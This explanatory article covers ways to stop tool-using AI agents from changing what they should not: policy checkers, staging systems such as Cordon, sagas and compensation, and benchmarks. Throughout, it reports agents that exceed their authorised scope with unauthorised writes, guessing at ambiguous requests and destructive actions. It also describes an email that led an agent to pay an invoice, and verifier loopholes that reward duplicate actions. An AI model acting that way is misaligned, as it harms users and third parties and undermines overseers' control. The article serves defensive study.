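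Six cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and Adam and colleagues didn't measure running time. Their prototype works on tools written in Rust, whose strict rules make the analysis reliable. They expect more false refusals with Python and JavaScript. If the tool runs on someone else's computer, the user also needs proof from that computer's hardware that it is running the analyzed code.

The analysis also covers only the tool's own code. For the enrolment tool, it would find a request to the registration system but not the fee rule that the request triggers. A contract learned from traces can include the fee, but it can miss a rare operation that appears in no trace and that code analysis can find.

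### Who writes the limit for a task?

Even a perfect list of a tool's effects wouldn't show which of them the user wants. An organisation can write one policy for all tasks, as in Brooker's refund example, so that people can review it in advance and it works the same way every time. But the right limit often depends on the task. In one of the sessions, an agent copied a configuration file into a project and then published the project. Publishing was harmless if the file contained only debugging settings, but leaked a secret if the file contained a key. A fixed sandbox either allows publishing, which permits the leak, or forbids publishing, which makes the tool useless for a routine job.

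A language model could also write the policy for each request. Adam and colleagues cite Conseca, which does this, as evidence that the approach is feasible, but their own experiments assume that the software receives a correct policy before each call. The six correct decisions therefore show that the software can apply a suitable policy, but they don't show that anything can reliably produce one.

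Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the shop's written policy into formal rules. An agent working under these rules performed exactly as well as under hand-written ones, although the generated rules included some unnecessary checks. This is encouraging for translation, but it covers only one policy, which somebody had already written down. A request such as "get Ann into CS100" leaves the model to guess whether a waiting-list place would do. The model that writes the policy must also work only from the user's request and other trusted material. If it read the agent's incoming email, a stranger could write a message that widened the policy.

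The user can also approve each call. The user knows what they want, but people who see many approval requests stop reading them, and they may not understand the command they are approving. In Kamath and colleagues' software, a tool called action_confirmed records that the user agreed, and a rule can require this record before a write. If the model can call that tool at any time, however, the record proves only that the model reported an approval. It would be safer if the program that displays the approval request created the record.

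For Ann's enrolment, a mixture seems best. The university can permanently forbid agents from changing course limits, a model can propose the write set for the task, and the user can approve that set once instead of approving every call.

### Refusing by default

The example policy from Adam and colleagues denies everything except what it lists. If its writer forgets a permission the task needs, the task fails. If a policy instead allows everything except what it forbids, a forgotten prohibition can let the agent take a harmful action.

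Suppose the university has 40 tools and Ann's task needs two of them, read_course and enrol. The author of the policy overlooks each tool with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. Under default refusal, the task fails if the author overlooks either of the two, which has a probability of

1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%.

Under default permission, the author has to forbid the other 38 tools, and the probability of leaving at least one of them open is

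1 − 0.95³⁸ ≈ 86%.

An open tool does no harm unless the agent uses it, so 86% is not the probability of damage. But when a missing permission makes a task fail, people complain and someone adds it, whereas an excess permission can go unnoticed for years, until an agent uses it.

The same asymmetry can slowly weaken default refusal. People complain when the policy is too narrow but not when it is too wide, so every complaint is a reason to widen it. Someone tired of adding students one by one may permit the enrol tool for everybody, and the default then no longer protects the other students from that tool. Adam and colleagues expect users to switch off blanket restrictions that get in the way of their work. Default refusal therefore works best if adding a narrow permission is as easy as adding a broad one.

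### Rules about the order of calls

Some limits depend on what the agent did earlier. Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C, which checks every proposed call against earlier calls and the current state of the tools. It stores a trace of events, each recording the tool called, its arguments, the state just before the call and the output.

The most useful kind of rule is Before(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂). It means that whenever the agent calls tool P in circumstances φ₁, it must already have called tool P′ in a way that satisfies φ₂. If Tₜ is the tool called at step t, the rule is equivalent to

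∀t [Tₜ = P ∧ φ₁ → ∃t′ (t′ < t ∧ Tₜ′ = P′ ∧ φ₂)].

In the shop, for example, an agent may read an order only if it has identified a customer by email and that customer owns the order.

Other rules concern the future. After(open, close) requires an agent that opens a file to close it later. When the agent has just opened the file, the trace doesn't satisfy this rule yet, but it still could. Agent-C therefore doesn't ask whether the trace already satisfies the policy Ψ. It adds the proposed call to the trace τ and asks a logic solver whether

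τ ∧ Ψ

is satisfiable, which means that some continuation of the trace would satisfy the policy. If the solver doesn't find one, Agent-C discards the call. With a model whose internals are accessible, the software can go back to the point where the model began writing the call and have it write another. With a commercial model, it has to send the whole prompt again. After a fixed number of attempts, it gives up and records an error.

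A policy for Ann's enrolment could use a list that allows only read_course and enrol, plus two rules in Agent-C's notation:

```
Forall(enrol(student = s, course = c),
       s == "Ann" && c == "CS100")

Before(enrol(student = s, course = c), True,
       read_course(course = d),
       d == c && state(has_room(c)) == true)
```

The list is necessary because these rules restrict only the tools that they mention. The "state" expression looks up the course just before the enrolment. With 29 records in CS100, the checks give these results:

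1. The agent proposes drop(Bob, CS100). The tool isn't on the list, so the call fails.
2. It proposes enrol(Ann, CS200). The first rule excludes the course.
3. It proposes enrol(Ann, CS100). The second rule requires an earlier read_course, and no continuation can add a call to the past, so the solver finds no solution.
4. It calls read_course(CS100), which the policy allows.
5. It proposes enrol(Ann, CS100) again. The course has room, and the call goes through.

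Now suppose CS100 starts with 28 records and the system accepts a second record for the same student. The agent enrols Ann, gets a slow reply and repeats the call. The policy permits the repeated call because it names the right student and course, the agent has read the course, and there is still room. The fee rule charges Ann twice, the course reaches 30 records, and the next student finds it full.

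Adding `state(enrolled(s, c)) == false` to the second rule prevents the duplicate. But the remaining call can be harmful too, because if Ann can't pay the course fee, the nightly program may remove her from other courses. Someone who foresees this can add a rule about her balance, but a policy about calls covers only the consequences that somebody writes into it.

### What Agent-C proves

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the policy and Agent-C approves the next tool call, adding that call keeps the trace compliant. The proof holds for any model, whatever calls it proposes. It also holds when the solver runs out of time, because Agent-C then rejects the call.

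The guarantee is weaker for rules about the future. If an agent opens a file and then stops, Agent-C marks the run as ended in error, but it can't make the agent close the file. The theorem about complete runs covers only runs that end without such an error.

The theorem also covers only the record of calls, not everything the calls do. If the enrol tool secretly clears fee balances, the trace still complies. Agent-C relies on tool developers to supply the lookups, so a has_room function that counts wrongly makes the rule useless. Kamath and colleagues also assume that no other process changes the tools' state. On a shared system, Carol's agent can take the last place between the has_room lookup and the enrolment.

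The experiments used customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a standard test for agents, with 115 tasks in a shop and 50 at an airline.

| Tasks and model | Kept to policy: without limits | Kept to policy: Agent-C | Completed within policy: without limits | Completed within policy: Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, Qwen3-32B | 38% | 100% | 26% | 53% |
| Shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 100% | 77% | 80% |
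| Shop, GPT-5 | 92% | 100% | 71% | 74% |
| Airline, Qwen3-32B | 35% | 100% | 17% | 36% |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 100% | 42% | 44% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 71% | 100% | 38% | 43% |

The theorem predicts the 100%, and software that refused every call would achieve it too. The limits also didn't reduce the number of completed tasks, which is the more interesting result. One reason is that a run that breaks the policy doesn't count as completed, so preventing the violation gives the agent another chance to complete the task. The weakest model gained the most. In the shop with Qwen3-32B, two other systems kept fewer runs within the policy. AgentSpec, whose rules can't express properties of the tools' state, kept 84%, and DynaGuard, which uses a language model as judge, kept 77%. On the airline tasks, however, agents completed slightly more tasks under AgentSpec than under Agent-C.

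In 17 further shop tasks, a simulated customer tried to get something that the policy forbade. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of runs without limits and in none with Agent-C. Agent-C also increased the time Qwen3-32B took on an ordinary task by 44%, from 333 to 480 seconds.

### Programs written by the agent

Some agents write a short program instead of making a single call. If the program loops through a thousand calls, an enforcement point that checks them one at a time may refuse the last call after the other 999 have taken effect. A type checker can reject some of these programs before they run.

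This approach combines static checking with capabilities, Hardy's references that carry permission. In a language with capability types, a function's type includes the capabilities it can use. Suppose the agent's program receives one capability, for Ann's record in CS100. If the program tries to clear a fee balance, the checker detects that the program lacks the necessary capability and prevents it from running. The checker also has to track capabilities that a program stores or passes on, or else a function could use one after its permission was supposed to end.

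This protects only against operations that require a capability. If any program can call a general network library, the agent can write its own request to the registration system. As with Agent-C, someone also has to ensure that the tool behind each capability does what its type declares, because a type that grants permission to write Ann's record doesn't show the fee.

### A footprint for each role

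Separate limits for each agent don't prevent write skew, the failure that let a 31st student into CS100. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a similar problem in medical billing. An Arizona health programme covers three detailed drug tests in 90 days for patients who have gone that long without a positive result. After a positive screening test, it covers only one detailed test in seven days. A billing agent that hasn't seen the new result would approve a test that the programme won't pay for.

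His solution, Agentic Redux, gives each role a footprint. One lists the processes in the organisation, such as booking a place or charging a fee, and writes down every state variable that each process reads or writes. Processes with similar footprints go to the same role. If procs(r) is the set of processes for role r, then

footprint(r) = ⋃ footprint(p), over all p in procs(r).

An agent in role r receives only the values of these variables from the state. In the calculus, an agent is a function whose only other input is a stream of outside responses, such as a language model's output. A booking agent that never receives fee balances therefore can't leak them.

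Agents can't change the state directly. They propose actions to a central program, which handles one proposal at a time. For a state s and a proposed action a, it does the following:

1. It computes ŝ, the state that a would produce.
2. It tests every invariant on ŝ.
3. If all of them hold, ŝ becomes the new state. Otherwise s stays as it was, and the program rejects the proposal or passes it to a person.
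4. It adds one entry to a permanent log.

If CS100 has 29 records, Ann's proposal succeeds because it brings the total to 30, and Carol's then fails because it would bring the total to 31. The agents can't both act on an old count, because the program tests each proposal against the current state.

Sterling's main theorem is that if the invariants hold at the start, they hold in every state the system can reach, whatever the agents propose. A person who takes over a decision may still break them. The argument is simple, because the central program tests each new state before accepting it. The formal proofs call for some caution because Sterling estimates that a language model wrote about 90% of the appendix containing them, and he caught errors in earlier versions himself. He has published working code for medical billing and for the disclosure of security flaws. The theorem, however, treats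 the state as the program's own record. If ŝ is only a prediction of what a separate registration system will do, a fee rule missing from the prediction can still change Ann's balance.

The invariants also don't amount to a frame condition. Suppose that CS100 is full and the booking agent proposes to drop Bob. The new state has 29 records, which satisfies the limit. Bob's record is also in the booking role's footprint, because the agent has to read every enrolment to count them and Sterling's footprints don't separate reading from writing. An invariant tests a single state, so it can't compare the new state ŝ with the old state s, as the condition v′ = v requires.

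The designer could give the booking role no action for dropping students. If the role also has to handle withdrawals, the designer could add state variables for the list of students who had places at the start and for any withdrawal requests. An invariant could require that everyone on the list still has a place unless they asked to leave. The central program would then reject the proposal to drop Bob, and Ann's agent would have to report that the course is full.

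## Can changes be held back, checked or undone?

A check on a single call has to predict what the call will do. Instead, software can let the agent finish its work where it affects nobody else, compare the result with the write set, and only then change the real system. Programmers call this staging, and they call the moment the changes take effect the commit.

### Staging Ann's enrolment

Suppose the university gives Ann's agent a private copy of the registration system, with the same automatic rules and a fee of $400 for CS100. W still contains only Ann's enrolment. The set C of permitted consequences contains CS100's head count, its place on the list of open courses, Ann's balance and the outbox.

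The agent enrols Ann in the copy. It then notices that CS100 clashes with CS200 in her timetable, so it drops her from CS200. When it stops, software compares the copy with its starting state and lists the differences:

| State variable | Before | After | Changed by | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| enrolled(Ann, CS100) | no | yes | Agent | Yes, in W |
| size(CS100) | 29 | 30 | Head-count rule | Yes, in C |
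| balance(Ann) | $0 | $400 | Fee rule | Yes, in C |
| outbox | 12 messages | 13 messages | Message rule | Yes, in C |
| open(CS100) | yes | no | Closing rule | Yes, in C |
| enrolled(Ann, CS200) | yes | no | Agent | No |
| size(CS200) | 25 | 24 | Head-count rule | No |

The checker can discard the copy, or it can ask Ann whether she wants to leave CS200. She keeps her place there until she answers. Committing only the five permitted changes would work here, but it is risky in general because an agent may make one change assuming that another will also take effect.

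The rules had already run in the copy, so nobody had to predict the fee or the closure. The list also gives values. If the agent had enrolled Ann twice, the list would show her balance as $800, and the checker could reject the second fee. Temporary changes in the copy are also harmless. If the agent deleted Bob's record there and then restored it, nobody could have taken his place in the meantime.

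A list of differences can also miss a change. Suppose the agent enrols Ann, which adds a fee to her balance, and then clears the balance. The balance is $0 before and after, so it doesn't appear on the list, even though Ann no longer owes the fee. The checker also needs a record of the agent's own writes, all of which must be in W.

The copy has to run the same rules as the real system, but its outbox must not be connected to a mail server. If Carol joins another course while the agent works, the copy will be out of date, and replacing the real system with it would erase her enrolment. The commit should therefore apply only the listed differences, and a version check should stop the commit if CS100 has changed.

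### Cordon

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies staging to agents that edit files, run commands and send messages. In one example, an agent investigating a service failure reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a Slack message for the team on duty. Each step is routine, but the message leaks the key if the summary includes it. A check on the Slack call alone may not reveal where the text came from.

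Cordon therefore keeps a history of the task,

H = ⟨e₁, e₂, …⟩,

whose events include reads, tool calls, results, approvals and changes. The notation e ⇝ f means that information or state from event e influenced event f. For an effect s, the earlier events it depends on are

Dep(s) = {e : e ⇝\* s},

where the star allows any number of events in between. Dep(s) for the Slack message includes the reading of the logs, by way of the summary. In the earlier case of an agent that paid an invoice because of an email, a complete record of this kind would include the email.

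An effect commits when it becomes permanent or visible to others. The agent has exceeded its limits if

∃s, t: commit(s, t) ∧ ¬Allowed(s, Iₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ),

where Iₜ is what the user wants at time t, Aₜ is the authority the agent has then, and Pₜ is the system's policy. All three can change while the agent works. If Ann writes in the meantime that she no longer wants the course, her enrolment should not commit, even though it matched her request at the start. The formula doesn't settle how the software learns that she has changed her mind.

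A task runs as follows:

1. Cordon intercepts every tool call and assigns it to the task. If a tool can't describe its effects, Cordon blocks the call or records a violation.
2. It applies file changes to a private view of the workspace, which the agent's later reads also use. Outgoing messages and requests wait in a queue.
3. It labels each tool result and records which later steps used it.
4. At the end, it checks the dependencies, file changes and queued messages together. One rule forbids any path from a secret to an unauthorised recipient. Another limits a person's approval to one action on one object for a set time.
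5. If the checks succeed, Cordon moves the file changes into the real workspace and releases the queue. Otherwise it discards both.

Before step 5, Cordon saves a list of what it is about to commit, so that after a crash it can finish the file changes or reverse them. It doesn't resend a message that may already have gone out, unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

The third step is probably the hardest, because a language model can draw on anything in its context. If Cordon treated every later step as dependent on the secret, it would block a lot of harmless work, but if it recorded fewer dependencies, it could miss a real leak.

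### How well Cordon worked

Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows that each led to a forbidden effect, and ran them with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without protection, the effect took place in all 45. Their imitations of existing defences, such as tool rules, sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14 in time, detected 5 too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45.

In one case, a clean-up command deleted far more files than the policy allowed. A sandbox would not have blocked it because it stayed inside the permitted folder, but the staged list of deletions showed how many files would be removed.

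The perfect score should be read with some caution, because Chen and colleagues designed the workflows around five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address. The result shows that staging reveals violations that checks on single steps miss, but it doesn't show what share of real violations Cordon would catch.

The times below include waiting for approval:

| Arrangement | Mean time per task | Model calls | Tokens |
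|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25.6 s | 162 | 1.89 million |
| Cordon, all requests approved | 31.4 s | 119 | 1.36 million |
| Cordon, risky requests rejected | 23.6 s | 125 | 1.42 million |
| Cordon, some approved and some rejected | 31.1 s | 127 | 1.45 million |

Cordon could save time by ending some harmful runs early, but that wouldn't happen on harmless tasks. Its own processing took 22% to 23% of the running time, not counting approvals, which is a better guide to how much it slows agents down. It also copies the workspace before running a command, so large projects start more slowly. On subsets of two standard benchmarks, agents completed about as many tasks with Cordon as without it (90.0% against 87.5% on τ-bench, and 100% in both cases on Terminal-Bench).

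In 15 trials, Cordon discarded a failed step's staged changes in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the task could always continue. The best alternative, resetting the folder with the version-control program Git and deleting leftover files, allowed the task to continue in 12 trials. It failed where the agent had changed file permissions, which an ordinary Git reset doesn't restore.

### Degrees of reversibility

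Cordon can discard a file change because it controls the files, but it can't take back a message it has released. *Atomix*, by Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), sorts actions by whether a later action can undo them and whether software can delay them. On the first question, there are roughly three degrees:

- Reversible: the agent edits a file, and restoring the old version removes the change.
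- Compensatable: the agent books a hotel room. It can cancel the booking, but the traveller still pays a cancellation fee.
- Irreversible: the agent sends a confirmation email, which the recipient may read at once.

When an agent books a trip, Atomix lets it reserve the flight, hotel and car immediately, because the agent needs the providers' real answers. Atomix holds back the confirmation email and tells the agent that it is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations in reverse order and discards the email. In a test, Atomix released all 500 emails that should have gone out and none of the 500 that shouldn't. This depends on someone having classified the email tool correctly, because Atomix doesn't check the classification.

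The method was less impressive at recovering from technical faults. When each call had a 30% chance of a fault, it completed 17 of 30 shop tasks (57%) with nothing left over from failed steps. Most other methods did so in 0% to 7% of tasks, but replaying the task from a saved checkpoint worked in 16 of 30 (53%), which is not a statistically significant difference.

An action's reversibility also depends on the system and on what other people do. Deleting Bob's enrolment can be undone only until somebody takes his place, and Bird's agent could not undo the removal in the gym case.

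### Sagas

Compensation is older than language models. Databases usually protect a transaction, a group of changes that must succeed or fail together, by locking the records it uses. Locking causes deadlocks, as well as long delays if the transaction takes hours. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) cites an analysis in which the frequency of deadlocks grows with the fourth power of the number of records a transaction uses, so twice as many records would mean 16 times as many deadlocks.

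Their alternative, a saga, splits the long transaction into short ones, T₁ to Tₙ, which release their locks as they finish. Each step Tᵢ that might need undoing has a compensating transaction Cᵢ. The system guarantees that it will run either

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or, if it has to give up after step j,

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

For example, an agent might enrol Ann in a course, order her textbook and then try to reserve a laboratory place. If none is available, it cancels the textbook order and then drops Ann from the course.

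Other people can act between a step and its compensation, so a compensating transaction can't simply write back the old values. Suppose CS100 has a stored head count of 28. The agent enrols Ann, raising the count to 29, and then Carol joins, raising it to 30. If the agent compensates by writing back 28, the course has 29 students but a count of 28, so the system will admit two more and exceed the limit of 30 by one. The right compensation deletes Ann's record and subtracts one from the current count, giving 29. Garcia-Molina and Salem make the same point about airline seats.

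Compensation can also fail, for instance because of a programming error. *Sagas* suggests having a second version of the code ready or asking a programmer to repair the faulty code. The saga holds no locks during the repair, so others can keep working. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* recommends making each compensating step idempotent, so that repeating it has no further effect.

Some systems have a language model generate the compensating actions. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which generates them when it plans the work and runs them in reverse order after a failure. A generated action may be wrong, and *POLAR* argues that people can check such a rollback only after it has run.

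### Why compensation does not turn back time

Even a correct compensation may not produce the state that would have existed without the original action. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) explains this in terms of dependent transactions, which read what the original one wrote. Restoring a database completely would mean undoing the dependent transactions too, then those that depended on them, and so on. Compensation avoids this by leaving the dependent transactions in place.

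Suppose CS100 has 29 students and the agent enrols Ann by mistake. Dan wants the last place, finds the course full and joins CS200 instead. The agent then drops Ann:

| | CS100 | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Before the mistake | 29 students | Not yet enrolled |
| After the mistake and the compensation | 29 students | In CS200 |
| If the mistake had never happened | 30 students | In CS100 |

Dan is in the wrong course because of the agent, but a comparison of CS100's records would show no damage, since the course has the same students as before. Dan's change doesn't count as the agent's side effect either, because he made it himself.

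Dropping Ann doesn't undo every consequence for her either. Under the university's rules, a student who leaves a course still owes the fee, so the compensation must also include a refund. She may have read the message about the fee and cancelled something else to pay it. Korth and colleagues give the example of a customer who returns goods. The shop may already have ordered replacements and added the customer to a mailing list. Whether to reverse those steps too depends on the shop's policy and can't be derived from the original sale.

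### GoEX and checking afterwards

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed an early undo system for language-model agents. They argued that people often find it easier to judge a result than to judge code before it runs. GoEX therefore carries out the action, shows the user the outcome and offers to undo it.

GoEX has two ways of undoing a database change. The first asks the model to write a reverse operation and tests it on a small artificial database. This lets other users keep working, but the reverse operation may be wrong, and the test can't account for changes other people make before the user asks for the undo. The second keeps the database's own transaction open until the user decides whether to keep the change. This reliably restores the earlier state, but other users may have to wait. GoEX uses Git to undo changes to files.

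To undo a web service call, GoEX looks for a known reverse call and otherwise asks the model to invent one. It records whether the reverse call worked, in order to "allow the LLM to be wrong at most once". One mistake may be acceptable for a Slack message, but not for a payment. Developers who need more certainty can restrict the agent to calls whose reversals they have approved.

When an action can't be undone, GoEX limits the possible damage by restricting the agent's permissions. For instance, a user can let the agent read email but not send it.

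### When the reply is lost

Staging and compensation both depend on knowing whether an action took place. If the connection fails before the reply arrives, the agent gets the same error whether or not the system has recorded Ann's enrolment. Trying again could charge her twice, while giving up could leave her without a place.

*Callability Is Not Operability* tested this by dropping replies after a change had taken effect. Better tool interfaces reduced duplicated effects by 57 percentage points across 72 matched pairs of runs (95% confidence interval 38 to 76). In a smaller repetition with a persistent database, the weaker interfaces produced nine duplicates and the better ones none. The benefit was smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the other two models.

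An interface can let the agent look up what happened to a request, or it can make the request safe to repeat whether or not the first attempt succeeded. To make the enrolment request safe to repeat, the agent attaches a unique key to it. If the agent sends the request again with the same key, the system returns the first result without adding another record.

Lookups also helped agents report outcomes correctly. When a tool wrongly reported success or failure, letting agents check the actual state reduced false final reports by 28 percentage points on average. The reduction was 35 points for Qwen 3.7 Plus and 48 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already cautious enough to avoid those errors. An agent that mistakes a failed enrolment for a successful one may leave the task unfinished.

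The study also counts a safe abort as correct when the task's rules require one, for example, if CS100 filled up before the commit. A test that checked only whether Ann was enrolled would score an agent higher for exceeding the limit than for aborting.

Compensation can also go wrong when the original action succeeds late. arc42's *saga pattern* describes a case in which a charge times out, the program issues a refund, and the original charge then goes through.

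### Services that offer no staging

Many outside services act on a request immediately and give the agent no private copy to work on. What remains possible depends on the service:

| Service | Why staging is unavailable | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Email | The recipient can read the message once it arrives | Hold the message until the other steps succeed, or withhold permission to send |
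| Money transfers and physical actions | The effect may be final | Hold the request, ask for approval and limit the amount or the action |
| Hotel and airline bookings | The provider and other customers are affected at once | Choose refundable bookings and cancel them if a later step fails |
| Plugins with unknown effects | Nobody can list what a call will change | Block the plugin, or record the call for later investigation |

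Holding back a request works only if the agent doesn't need the answer yet. An agent can finish planning a trip before the confirmation email goes out, but it can't plan around a hotel room without knowing whether the room is available. If a task has two irreversible steps, the first may go through and the second fail, even if both were held back. Atomix reports such failures to a person.

Some services offer a dry run, which tests a request without carrying it out. Patil and colleagues mention Amazon's cloud services and Kubernetes as examples, and suggest that other services should offer previews for users to approve. The state can still change between the preview and the real request. An agent can also save a copy of what it is about to destroy, such as an email it is going to delete.

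Holding back a single risky call may be enough. The gym offered no way to stage changes, but the program running Bird's agent could have held the cancellation and told him that another member would lose first place on the waiting list.

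## How often do current agents change what they should not?

In one test of ordinary office tasks, agents changed something they did not have permission to change in 15% of runs, and the rate for individual models ranged from 5.5% to 26%. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced the models tested. OpenAI and Anthropic report that their newer models keep to their limits more often, but OpenAI also cancelled the release of one model partly because it failed to do so.

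### Comparing the state before and after

A test can save a system's state before the agent starts and compare it with the state at the end. The comparison wouldn't show who made each change on a shared system, but in a simulated one the agent is usually the only one acting, so every difference results from its calls.

Two benchmarks from 2024 do this in different ways. τ-bench, the set of shop and airline tasks built by Yao, Shinn and colleagues, has a target database for each task. A run passes only if the final database is identical to the target, so an agent that enrolled Ann and also deleted Bob's record would fail. But the method needs tasks with exactly one right outcome. If Ann wanted any course on a free morning, an agent that chose a different suitable course from the test's author would fail too.

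AppWorld, by Trivedi, Khot and colleagues, simulates nine everyday applications, including Gmail, Venmo and Amazon. According to *ProST* (2025), a study of small language models, AppWorld has 750 tasks and uses hand-written assertions to check the final database. Some assertions test for the requested result, and others test for collateral damage, for instance by checking that only certain tables changed. This lets several different outcomes pass, but it misses any damage that a task's author did not write an assertion to catch.

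Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, make failure the default for any change that the author didn't list. They built working copies of four services that companies use: Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Their software takes a snapshot of every table before and after a task, then lists the records that the agent added, deleted or modified. The author writes assertions about the expected differences, including how many there should be, and can name fields to ignore, such as timestamps. The score for a task is

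score = clean × (number of assertions satisfied),

where "clean" is 1 if every difference matches an assertion or an ignored field, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the two assertions in Ann's task are that exactly one enrolment record for her appears in CS100 and that the stored head count rises to 30. An agent that makes only these changes scores 2. If it also raises the course limit, it scores 0. The assertions define what the agent may change, as a write set does, but they also restrict the values, so a second record for Ann would fail. If the copy ran the university's fee rule, the author would also need an assertion for the fee.

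Pysklo and colleagues criticise τ-bench for checking only the target state and not unrelated changes. The criticism seems wrong for the original version, because a database with an unrelated change is no longer identical to the target.

Nine models attempted 224 tasks without any documentation of the services. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored highest, with 88.1 points out of 100, and Llama 4 Scout scored lowest, with 38.0. DeepSeek-V3.2 satisfied every assertion without side effects on 76% of tasks, and Llama 4 Scout did so on 29%. These figures don't show how often the agents caused side effects, because an agent can score zero either by doing nothing or by finishing the task and also deleting a stranger's file.

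### What the comparisons miss

Even the recorded state can have gaps. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) took correct runs, added a mistake to each by hand, and tested whether the benchmark's checking program detected it. He explicitly treats the checks as postconditions and frame conditions, citing McCarthy and Hayes as well as Borgida and colleagues.

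One AppWorld task is to send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The correct run sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, so one coworker received two requests and an extra notification, and the run still passed. The assertions check which tables changed and that no older request was edited or deleted. They also match each new request to an expected share by its recipient, so the duplicate matches the same share as the original, and no assertion checks the number of new requests.

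Abrich repeated the last write in 48 AppWorld tasks:

- The tests rejected 9 of the runs.
- In 33, the run passed but the repeat had added nothing to AppWorld's count of writes, so it may have been harmless.
- In 6, the repeat made a real extra change and the run passed.

The 6 came from two task templates, and adding one assertion about the number of new records to each fixed them without rejecting any correct run. By contrast, the tests rejected all 168 runs in which Abrich had left work out or entered a wrong value. He warns that he wrote his edits after reading the checking programs, so his counts don't estimate how common such gaps are.

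WorkArena, a set of browser tasks on ServiceNow, has a different gap in its checks. Its checking program checks the requested fields of a form and relies on a script in the web page to detect changes to any others. Submitting the form loads a new page, which can erase the script's warning. When Abrich ran the check only after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which he had filled in an extra field. Running it after every field caught more of them, but it still missed text fields and links to other records if he filled them in last.

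These gaps also affect training, because developers use such tests to reward agents. Abrich identifies three published methods that would give the duplicate payment request the same full reward as the correct run. Such training would neither encourage nor discourage duplicates. Agents made the same payment request twice in 29 of AppWorld's failed baseline runs.

Other changes never appear in the tables. Pysklo and colleagues leave notifications out of their copies, reasoning that the agent can't see them and they don't matter for evaluation, but they do matter to the people who receive them. In CS100, such a test would miss a message to everyone on the waiting list if the system sent it automatically. Comparing snapshots also can't show that an agent read a confidential file, or that it deleted Bob's record and restored it before the second snapshot.

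### One run in seven

*Task Success Is Not Enough* gives the most direct answer for ordinary requests, using a benchmark that compares an agent's writes with an authorised set. Eleven models each attempted 201 tasks once. The paper reports that 15.2% of the 2,211 runs contained an unauthorised write, and that about half of these runs affected somebody outside the organisation.

| Model | Goal reached | Unauthorised write | Unauthorised write that outsiders could see |
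|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% | 12.4% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% | 14.4% |

DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 reached the goal almost equally often, but DeepSeek made unauthorised writes three times as often. Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the gym case, was near the middle of the eleven models.

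The rate depended heavily on whether the request was ambiguous, as it was in 45 of the tasks. For example, a user might ask the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when there were two with that subject. The models had an explicit instruction to ask in such cases, but in 38.8% of these runs they picked an interpretation and acted. For the remaining tasks the rate was 8.4%. The most common problem there was unrequested help, such as commenting on the internal ticket when asked only to reply to a customer about an outage.

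The models acted on ambiguous requests without asking far more often when the request concerned a record linked to others, such as one meeting in a weekly series, than when the record stood alone (76.1% of runs versus 10.6%). A registration system has many such links between records.

The benchmark's most quoted figure will probably be that 12.8% of successful runs contained an unauthorised write. About three-quarters of that figure comes from ambiguous tasks, which have no goal conditions, so every run on them counts as successful, even when the agent guessed. For tasks with a definite goal, only 4.1% of successful runs contained an unauthorised write (95% interval 2.2% to 6.4%).

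People can also disagree about what a request permits. Three annotators who didn't know the benchmark's verdicts reviewed a sample of writes. A clear majority of them agreed on 78 writes, and their judgment matched the benchmark's on 72 of those. If only writes that reach outsiders count as violations, the overall rate falls from 15.2% to 7.6%.

Telling agents to confirm before they write reduced violations by 52% to 71% in three models, but it also lowered the share of goals they reached by 13 to 17 percentage points. That tradeoff is probably not worth it when an agent comments on a ticket, but it may well be when it emails a customer.

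Rates from other tests are much higher. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) cites SABER, a benchmark that judges coding agents by the final state of their workspace. Every model tested on it took harmful actions in more than 54% of cases. Models with 9 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, did about as badly as models with 397 billion. The two benchmarks have different tasks and count different things, so the gap between 54% here and 15% for office agents doesn't mean that coding agents are more careless.

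### Developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic test newer models before release and publish the results in system cards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, says that the model stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. In simulated browsing and office work, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or losing data.

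The overview gives no rate for either result. Half as many flags could mean a fall from 2% to 1% or from 0.02% to 0.01%, and the flags also cover misbehaviour other than changes outside the scope. The starting point matters too. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, says that Sol was a lot worse on destructive actions than Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. It also strongly objects to drawing conclusions about a model's alignment from flags on mundane tasks. That objection matters less here, because users need to know whether an agent deletes the wrong file during mundane work, even if the answer reveals little about how it would behave in an unusual situation.

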